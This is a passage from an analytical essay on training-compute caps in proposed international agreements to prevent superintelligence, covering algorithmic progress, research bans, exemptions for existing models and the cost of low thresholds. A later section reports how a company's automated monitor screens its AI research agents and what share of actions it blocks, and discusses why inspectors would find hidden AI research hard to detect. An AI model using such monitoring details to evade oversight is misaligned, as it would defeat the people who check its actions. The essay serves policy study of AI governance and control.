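years = ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly progress)

The MIRI researchers' cap is 1/500 of Grok 4's estimated training compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap would match Grok 4 after ln(500) ÷ ln(3), or about 5.7 years. The table also gives results for ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is 1/50 of Grok 4's estimated compute. The last column uses the invented danger level of 10^29 FLOP from the earlier example.

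| Yearly progress | Source | 10^25 to Grok 4 (years) | 10^24 to Grok 4 (years) | 10^24 to 10^29 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.6 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 16× | MIRI, middle result | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The two Grok 4 columns show how long it would take to reach the 2025 frontier, which was not superintelligence. Calculating the time to superintelligence this way requires knowing how much compute superintelligence needs. The last column shows the time only if that amount is 10^29.

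The catch-up rates are also less suitable for the last column. A developer under the cap could use existing models to help train a new one as good as Grok 4. Once capped runs matched the best existing models, developers would have no better model to learn from, and progress would probably slow toward the frontier rate.

Because the formula is logarithmic, lowering the cap adds little time. A cap ten times lower adds about two years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, ten months if it improves 16-fold, and seven months if it improves 60-fold. A lower cap therefore adds less time when progress is fast, even though fast progress is the main argument for a low cap.

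The 500-fold gap probably also overstates the improvement a capped run would need, because xAI used a lot of compute relative to Grok 4's capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, with similar performance from about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached the same broad score band as Grok 4 on the index that MIRI used, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Judged by benchmark scores alone, a run at the cap would need only a fourfold improvement in efficiency to match Grok 4. That would take about 15 months if efficiency improved threefold a year, or six months if it improved 16-fold a year. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of newer and smaller models, so the real gap is probably wider than fourfold, but it could be much narrower than 500-fold.

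### Twenty years of progress

Over the 20 years of ControlAI's plan, threefold progress a year would give a total improvement of:

3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion

Matching Grok 4 would then take about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under three minutes at the speed the MIRI researchers assume. Progress may well slow long before that, since nobody has shown that such efficiency is possible. But if progress continued for 20 years at even the slowest rate in the table, no fixed cap above the level of ordinary computing could remain effective.

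For a 500-fold margin to last 20 years, yearly progress could be no more than:

500^(1/20) ≈ 1.36, or 36% a year

At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability would halve about every 27 months. It halves every seven or eight months if progress is threefold a year, and every three months if it is 16-fold a year. A 20-year plan with a fixed cap therefore has to slow algorithmic progress to roughly between a third and a ninth of its recent pace, or even less if MIRI's highest figure is right.

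ControlAI's regulator could lower its threshold instead, and the plan's ban on using AI to improve AI might slow progress somewhat.

### Why the MIRI researchers would also restrict research

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. Article VIII of their draft covers work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. That includes:

- much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI
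- ways to spread training across many small sites, or to get around the compute thresholds
- better methods for manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A division of the Coalition Technical Body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, which means governments monitor it. Countries would have to prevent banned research on their territory and could not fund, teach or publish it. The article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

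Inspectors check any training run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved techniques. This also helps enforce the research ban, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Nobody checks smaller runs, so a researcher could still test new ideas on small models.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. The most basic is the steady progress described above. Using the threefold estimate, they point out that the chip clusters inspectors must find would shrink to a third of their size each year. Their limit of sixteen H100s would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think might be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

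They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The coalition could see steady progress coming and adjust, but it might get no warning of a jump. Their last reason is that someone might succeed with an approach other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on. The researchers expect such an approach to need far less compute, so the cap would do little to stop it.

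Barnett similarly thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### The cost and the difficulty of a research ban

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they answer several objections to it. They hope the ban would do negligible damage to science outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. Biologists and doctors could keep using the AI they already have and build specialised tools with approved methods.

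The harder problem is deciding which AI research is specialised. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and it became the basis of nearly all general-purpose AI. Under Article VIII, a translation project might have looked like a permitted application until it succeeded. The Technical Body could reclassify the work afterwards, but by then people would know the method. To keep such methods from spreading, officials would have to restrict a lot of specialised research that never leads to anything general.

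The ban might also miss much of what drives progress. Epoch AI's newsletter post argues that most of the recent gains may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. A ban on research into training methods could cover new ways of filtering or generating data, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from paying experts to write better examples. Inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would need a rule about how good that data may be, and the draft doesn't contain one.

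Scher and colleagues base their case for enforcement on how few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Penalties would deter most researchers, who want to obey the law and stay employed. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

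Those numbers are much larger outside the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The draft predicts that intelligence agencies would notice large secret projects but concedes that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. He also warns that tracking people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

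A ban on algorithmic research could still be useful if some people evaded it, because the 36% calculation doesn't require progress to stop. Ending open publication, conferences and most funding might slow progress a great deal. Nobody has tried this with a field as large and commercially valuable as AI, so there is little evidence about how much progress would slow.

### Would progress slow down without large experiments?

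If better methods depend on large training runs, the cap might also slow algorithmic progress, as the research ban is meant to. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives some evidence that better methods do depend on scale. It found that transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older design, with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Most of the gains it studied came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, and the benefits of both grow with scale.

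On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas comes from a few old ideas that help more as companies train larger models. A cap would stop that benefit from growing. The study estimates progress of only 2.23-fold a year for models of about 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a 500-fold margin would last nearly eight years.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error. Tadepalli gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Researchers can make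 each discovery only once, and they have already made some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

There are good reasons not to count on it, though. Gundlach's team ran no experiment larger than 10^18 FLOP, so their result for 10^23 FLOP extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. In the year before Epoch AI's post, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and the post attributes the improvement mainly to better data. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* also finds that better methods have the largest effects below the frontier, where every capped run would be.

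In the same study, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the rest adopted the most efficient developer's methods, they could use up a large part of a 500-fold margin without any new research. The Technical Body could prevent this by keeping the most efficient existing methods off the list of approved techniques, but a cap or a research ban would not prevent it.

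### Could the cap fall instead?

A government that doesn't want to ban research could lower the cap as methods improve. Barnett says a threshold must come down if it would otherwise let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model. All three plans allow such changes.

Lowering the cap as algorithms improve could work for a few years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years to keep the best permitted model equally capable. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, the cap would have to fall that far in 20 months. After 20 years of threefold annual progress, the cap would be about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than a second. Long before then, the rule would cover ordinary computers and be impossible to enforce.

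The coalition would also have to measure algorithmic progress accurately, which researchers can't yet do. Suppose it cut the cap threefold each year while methods actually improved 16-fold. After three years, the best permitted run would be equivalent to a run about 150 times the original cap using the original methods. Testing would reveal the mistake only after someone had trained the models. Either the United States or China could then block a lasting correction, while companies in both countries were losing permission for runs that had been legal the year before.

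Lowering the cap over time is much more practical if something else slows algorithmic progress first. If progress slowed to 36% a year, the coalition could keep the capability of permitted models constant by halving the cap every 27 months, and the limit on hidden clusters would take about nine years to fall from sixteen H100s to one.

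## What does a cap on new training do about models that already exist?

Lowering a training cap does not affect models already trained. Under the MIRI researchers' draft, a university would break the rules by training a new model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but xAI could keep selling access to Grok 4, which was trained with about 250 times as much compute. If countries signed the draft in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra would also stay in use, though its training reportedly used 900 times as much compute as the cap allows.

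Miotti's 2023 proposed treaty avoided this oddity by forbidding the possession and use of large models as well as their training. The MIRI researchers decided against that, partly because they thought a ban on use would fail and that the models of 2025 were safe to run.

### Why the draft leaves existing models alone

A ban on use would fail for models whose weights (their trained parameters) are public, because anyone can copy the files and no government could recall them. Scher and colleagues expect many of the existing models above the cap to have public weights.

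That argument doesn't apply to closed models such as GPT-5, because OpenAI keeps the weights to itself and a government could order it to switch the model off. The case for leaving closed models in use depends on their being safe. Scher and colleagues wrote only that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" that running them would substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

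Inspection is much easier if running a model is safe. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let a model answer questions, and they wouldn't need to read those questions.

The exemption covers every model that exists when the agreement takes effect, so each month of delay adds newer and stronger models to it. Companies that saw an agreement coming would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs before it took effect.

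### How much post-training the limit allows

Although people could keep using existing models, the draft would forbid them to change one with more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The rule of thumb for training compute shows how much text that allows:

tokens = 10^23 ÷ (6 × parameters used per token)

For DeepSeek-V3, this comes to about 450 billion tokens, or 3% of the text DeepSeek trained it on. For Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, it comes to about 41 billion. A hospital could adapt either model to its own records, though it would need approval to use more than 10^22 FLOP.

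The limit is much more restrictive for reinforcement learning, which developers have used heavily since late 2024 to make models better at reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran as fast as in the main training run, that is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for rounding, the difference is two to twelve times the post-training limit.

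Few developers publish such figures for later models, but Grok 4 must have exceeded the limit by more. To stay within it, xAI would have had to use less than 0.02% of Grok 4's compute for post-training. Even a share as small as DeepSeek-V3's, 0.18%, would have put Grok 4 at nine times the limit, and developers have since moved more of their compute into post-training.

The limit would therefore stop anyone from repeating the kind of training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model. It wouldn't stop improvements that leave the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts or software that lets a model work through a long task. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better, and want the Technical Body to watch for this. But the article on testing gives the Technical Body explicit power to test only models from training or post-training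 declared under the agreement. That wording wouldn't cover an older model that nobody had retrained.

An existing model could also generate training data for a new one. Aguirre's accounting would count the compute used to generate that data toward the new model's total, whereas the MIRI researchers' draft counts only the compute used to adjust the new model's parameters. Inspectors could still refuse the training run, because methods of generating data must be on the list of approved techniques.

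### The step before superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research, because such an AI could find more efficient training methods and so make up for the limits on chips. They therefore worry about what existing models could contribute to that research.

The cap is low largely because of this nearer target. Completed training runs are strong evidence against a cap of 10^24 FLOP if the only aim is to prevent superintelligence. They are weaker evidence if the aim is to prevent a capable AI researcher, which may be only a little beyond existing models. Suppose, for illustration, that training such a researcher takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^26 would prevent it for about two years, and a cap of 10^24 for a little over six.

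An AI that does research as well as a good engineer isn't superintelligent under either of the draft's definitions, and it might do no harm by itself. Scher and colleagues would prevent it mainly because it could build superintelligence. The agreement therefore has to prevent a second kind of AI, which is hard to separate from ordinary products. Companies want models that can write and test software, which is much of what an AI researcher does. The Technical Body could check training data for signs that a developer was teaching a model to automate AI research, but a model that is good at programming in general might learn to do it anyway.

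### Have the models of 2026 reached that step?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their proposal would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They said a limit on training would stop being enough once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could substantially automate AI development. Governments would then have to control how people run that model as well as how they train the next one.

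The most detailed evidence on automation comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure was below 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work.

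Anthropic took these measurements itself, from internal records that include Slack messages. It found no part of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* also reports this. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* notes that OpenAI published its own update on automating research that month. OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements.

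A share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, the research would go faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The true factor could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people spend time supervising Claude. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

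A speedup of less than twofold could still be "substantial", a term the draft does not quantify. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, raised a similar point about an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic's argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If algorithmic progress were 1.35 times as fast as the threefold estimate, the 500-fold gap between the cap and Grok 4 would last about 4.2 years instead of 5.7.

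Outsiders have few ways to check the companies' figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. But Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

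### Could automated research keep accelerating?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to examine the stricter question of whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more people or more chips. The model is especially relevant to a cap because it includes the case where training compute stops growing.

In their basic model, two effects determine how fast researchers find better methods. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. Better methods also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if:

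a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when training methods become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. That same 1% gain changes AI capability by c percent, and a 1% rise in capability changes the rate of discovery by b percent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below one because new ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to make up the difference.

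Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. At 15%, research productivity doubles every five points. Based on the gains that AI engineers report, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which means productivity doubles about every eight points.

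They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger and could reach that point soon. They call the calculation rough. It relies on engineers' own reports, and they found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI that does research.

Their model also includes reasons to doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence. AI might get much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at everything else. The research might also run short of computing power for experiments. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs.

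The draft agreement would restrict those experiments, since it counts any that adjust a model's parameters as training. But runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete about 1,600 runs of that size a day, by Lee's estimate of its speed. Inspectors would have to recognise these runs as parts of one research project. The draft makes this somewhat easier by counting a large search over training settings as a training run.

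Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but the MIRI researchers' condition is weaker, and the leading companies may already have met it. If the companies' reports are even roughly accurate, the August 2025 judgement that running existing models wouldn't substantially help create superintelligence is out of date.

In its May 2026 summary of the draft, MIRI kept the same thresholds and did not discuss whether newer models had met this condition. The July 2026 conference version also kept the cap.

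### What limits on running models would require

If existing models can already help with AI research, a lower training cap can't replace limits on inference. Cutting the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would leave all of those models running. The cut would also delay progress for less time, because the models would be helping to find more efficient training methods. If training efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut adds about two years, but that would fall to about one year if AI help made efficiency triple every six months.

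Aguirre's plan already limits how fast a model may run, and ControlAI's ban on using AI to improve AI would apply to existing models immediately. The MIRI researchers' draft includes a partial limit, because its research ban applies whether a person or a model does the work. MIRI also describes requiring facilities to confirm that their chips perform no prohibited training or research.

It is hard to check whether existing models are being used for AI research. Slow connections between chips can hamper training while still allowing models to run, but a model uses chips in much the same way whether it is designing a training method or writing a business letter. Inspectors would have to examine the work itself or trust software to do it.

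Anthropic's internal figures give an example of what that could involve. In August 2026, about 30,000 of its AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Mint. An automated monitor screened every action before agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

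So a company can, by its own account, screen its own agents on a very large scale. An international inspector would have a harder job. Anthropic wants its agents to do AI research and checks them for dangerous behaviour, whereas an inspector would have to find the research itself, among users who might be hiding it. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult such monitoring would be, and warn that it might become impossible if models keep improving before an agreement begins.

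Under the draft, owners must switch off their chips if the Technical Body can't get enough assurance that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. That could shut down the services that the exemption for existing models was meant to preserve. Governments might instead withdraw the strongest closed models and leave older ones running.

Withdrawal wouldn't work for models with public weights, and the limit of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities was designed around training. Running a model takes far less computing power. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so at the speed the MIRI researchers assume, sixteen H100s could produce at most:

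(1.6 × 10^16) ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 200,000 tokens per second

Memory limits usually keep real systems well below that speed. Even a tenth of it would match about 3,000 people thinking at seven tokens a second, the rate Aguirre assumed. DeepSeek-V3 isn't known to be able to automate AI research. If a model with public weights could do so, governments would have to track down clusters even smaller and harder to find than the ones the draft covers.

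## What harmless AI would a low cap forbid, and would a lighter rule do the same job?

By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. If the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI had always existed, it would have blocked all of these models, though none was a superintelligence. They set the cap that low partly to guard against better training methods. The more useful AI the cap would forbid, the more people would give up for that protection, and the sacrifice is justified only if a lighter rule couldn't protect them equally well.

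### How many models each threshold would catch

Outsiders can count only the models that developers have made public, and they have to estimate the compute used to train many of them. The table gives counts from mid-2025, with projections for compute levels that few models had reached by then.

| Training compute above (FLOP) | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 in May 2025 | Epoch AI |
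| 10^24 | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 | 33 in mid-2025, and possibly 22 more | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | About 10 by 2026 (projection) | Epoch AI |
| 10^27 | More than 100 by 2030 (projection) | Epoch AI |

None of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP had a training compute estimate as high as 10^27, though eight had no numerical estimate. The counts are more than a year old and have almost certainly grown. If the projection for 2030 is right, Aguirre's cap would also forbid many models by then.

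The projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or have very many users. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 were notable. Such projections therefore miss more models the further a threshold falls behind the frontier.

The first two rows also show roughly how much work the MIRI researchers' monitoring would involve. If 324 models had passed 10^23 FLOP and at most 100 of them had passed 10^24, at least 224 were in between. American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve each of those training runs in advance, along with an unknown number between 10^22 and 10^23.

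All these figures are rough. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of thirty. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP might have used only 3 × 10^23, which the MIRI researchers' cap would allow. Inspectors who could see a developer's code and data would know much more about how much compute a model used.

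Of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, 30 are language models and the other three generate video. A threshold at that level therefore applies almost entirely to general-purpose AI, which is the concern of all three plans. One has to look between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to find specialised models that a cap would forbid.

### Biology models and other hard cases

ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, designs new proteins. Its developers reported that the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 7% more than the MIRI researchers would allow.

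Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released with Nvidia and several universities in 2025, does similar work with DNA. It can predict which mutations are likely to cause disease, and it can write new sequences. The full version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

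So the MIRI researchers' cap would have forbidden both models unless the Technical Body exempted them. ControlAI's licensing threshold and Aguirre's cap would have affected neither. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none.

| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI researchers' cap | ControlAI's licence | Aguirre's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
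| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | About 2 × 10^20 | Allowed | Not needed | Allowed |
| ESM3 | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Forbidden unless exempt | Not needed | Allowed |
| Evo 2 | Analyses and writes DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Forbidden unless exempt | Not needed | Allowed |
| Movie Gen (Meta) | Generates video | Slightly under 10^25 | Forbidden unless exempt | Not needed | Allowed |
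| Sora (OpenAI) | Generates video | Probably above 10^25 | Forbidden unless exempt | Needed | Allowed, but must be reported |

Evo 2 is not entirely harmless. Its developers were worried about misuse, so they left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. A law against biological weapons might reasonably restrict a model like this. But the MIRI researchers' draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, and it is clearly too broad if it forbids a model that predicts DNA and can't plan, persuade anyone or do AI research.

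Forbidding these two models would have done fairly little practical harm. EvolutionaryScale could have complied by training ESM3 for slightly less time. Evo 2 also comes in a smaller version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens using about 10^23 FLOP, which would have needed only approval. Biologists could also keep using the full version, because the draft exempts existing models. The greater harm would come later, if biologists needed much bigger models and couldn't train them.

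### Who could grant an exemption

Article IV of the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can allow supervised training above the cap of 10^24 FLOP. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would need a reason to refuse them.

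An exemption also frees a developer from the draft's presumption that training above the limits is an attempt to build a superintelligence.

The Executive Council appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, and it can veto any exemption. An exemption doesn't need a vote in its favour, but either the United States or China can block it. A drug company in either country might have to wait while the other country's officials decided whether its model was really medical. Article IV sets no deadline for these decisions and doesn't define what counts as safe. Governments could make the exemptions more dependable by listing exempt fields in the agreement, with a test for each.

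Better exemptions would solve the problem for most specialised models but wouldn't help much with general-purpose ones, which make up most of what the cap forbids. A language model that helps a doctor with a diagnosis can also help a programmer with AI research, so an exemption for its medical uses would allow the kind of system that the MIRI researchers want to stop.

### What the cap would cost

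Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and lose the United States its technological lead. They add that verification might leak sensitive information. They don't quantify any of these drawbacks.

Some of the loss from a low cap would follow from any rule that delayed superintelligence, even one that stopped nothing else. Carlsmith notes that about 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. This loss is serious, but it isn't an argument against a low cap in particular.

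A low cap also gives up whatever weaker AI could have done during the wait. That loss could be large, because the MIRI researchers expect the halt to last for decades. Carlsmith points out that a slowdown is easier to justify if AI short of superintelligence can reduce people's risk of dying from other causes. A cap that forbids such AI therefore weakens the case for waiting.

Epoch AI's projections provide some evidence about the investment at stake. In its middle projection from May 2025, the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, with $30 billion and $1 trillion as plausible extremes. Epoch AI also calculated that training all of that year's notable models would take around 50 gigawatts of power, about half of what forecasters expected AI to use worldwide.

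A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid nearly all of that training. The figures don't show how much investors would lose, because data centre owners could use many of the same chips to run existing models. Their income would depend on how much customers would pay for models that had stopped improving. Chipmakers could do worse than data centre owners, since the draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly production to the number of chips needed to replace old ones and expand modestly.

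Scher and colleagues rejected two stricter measures, ending the production of AI chips and destroying the chips that exist. Ending production would be simpler than tracking every new chip, but under either measure people would lose the benefits of running AI that is already considered safe. They describe their choice as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, and they accept that they may not have found the best balance.

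### A cap at or just above the frontier

A government that found these losses too high could set its cap near the size of the largest training run completed so far, as Aguirre does with 10^27 FLOP. Developers could then repeat any past run and build new products at the same scale. Biologists could train a successor to Evo 2 with more than 400 times as much compute.

The drawback is that models would keep improving as training methods did. The choice between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP comes down to how long the lower cap delays this. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the lower cap would match a run at the higher one, with today's methods, after:

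ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

At MIRI's middle estimate of 16-fold progress a year, the delay would be about two and a half years. The delay would be the same whether superintelligence takes 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP with today's methods, as long as both caps start below the danger level. So the low cap would gain two and a half to six years, but it would forbid nearly every large model that companies now train.

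Supporters of the higher cap can reply that governments could gain time in other ways. The MIRI researchers' limits on AI research would work with a cap of any size. If those limits held progress to 36% a year, a cap a thousand times lower would gain governments more than 22 extra years, but they might not need all that time. A frontier cap would also be easier to enforce.

The MIRI researchers' best argument for the lower cap is that a research ban might fail. If someone found a much more efficient training method, developers at a frontier cap could immediately use it to train something more powerful than any existing model, whereas developers at the lower cap might only catch up with existing models. The thousandfold gap between the two caps is a safety margin against unexpected discoveries, and its value depends on how likely they are.

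Scher and colleagues also cite arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. These examples show that countries will sometimes accept such limits, but they are weaker support for this particular one, because everyone knew what a battleship or a warhead could do, and because the draft would leave the existing large models in use.

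Other proposals fall between the two caps or combine several levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a treaty by Tolga Bilge that would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. At least 12 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list exceeded that amount. The treaty would also reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, so private companies would face a lower limit than under the MIRI researchers' draft.

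### Audits, with a pause only if they find danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a treaty whose restrictions would depend on what auditors find. A developer whose training crossed a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, its protection against theft and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable, but a developer that satisfied the auditors could continue.

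A lighter rule would mean some paperwork and delay for a model like Evo 2 instead of a ban. Governments could also start soon, since Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had all set up safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025.

The treaty would fail if the auditors approved a dangerous model. The proposal acknowledges that testing AI is still an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a test can greatly change a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify that a system is safe.

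Bad results can be hard to interpret too. Scholefield and her co-authors discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon. But a model that answers them all might not be much help either, since making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Righetti suggests that testers first ask what evidence would persuade a government to act, then design tests that could provide it, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people could do the work with a model's help.

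Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, so an unclear test result would stop training. If auditors instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, an unclear result would let training continue. With today's tests, most results for a very capable model would probably be unclear, so the choice between these rules could determine whether the treaty permits or forbids almost everything above its threshold.

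Scher and colleagues object to relying on regulators at all, because nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make an advanced AI share human values. Auditors might discover that a model was dangerous without anyone knowing how to fix it. Governments would then need a halt much like the one in the draft, but a dangerous model would already exist.

The two sides could still agree about what to do first. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might build up to a full agreement, though they call this a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation. The two countries would first share information and track chips, then notify each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban. The early stages would give inspectors the kind of access that a conditional treaty needs.

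### A slowdown lasting about a decade

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Six people wrote its essay, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. According to Axios' *First look*, the essay recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed between the major powers, in which several companies in several countries would keep making AI more capable, but slowly. Companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

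This plan would let people benefit from better AI throughout the slowdown, and researchers could study each new generation of models before anyone built the next. Unlike the other plans, it aims to get the world ready for superintelligence, because its authors don't think people can prevent it forever.

Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A rough calculation shows how strict that would be. Suppose that in one year without restraint, companies use five times as much training compute and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. To spread that growth over ten years, governments could allow only:

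15^(1/10) ≈ 1.31, or 31% a year

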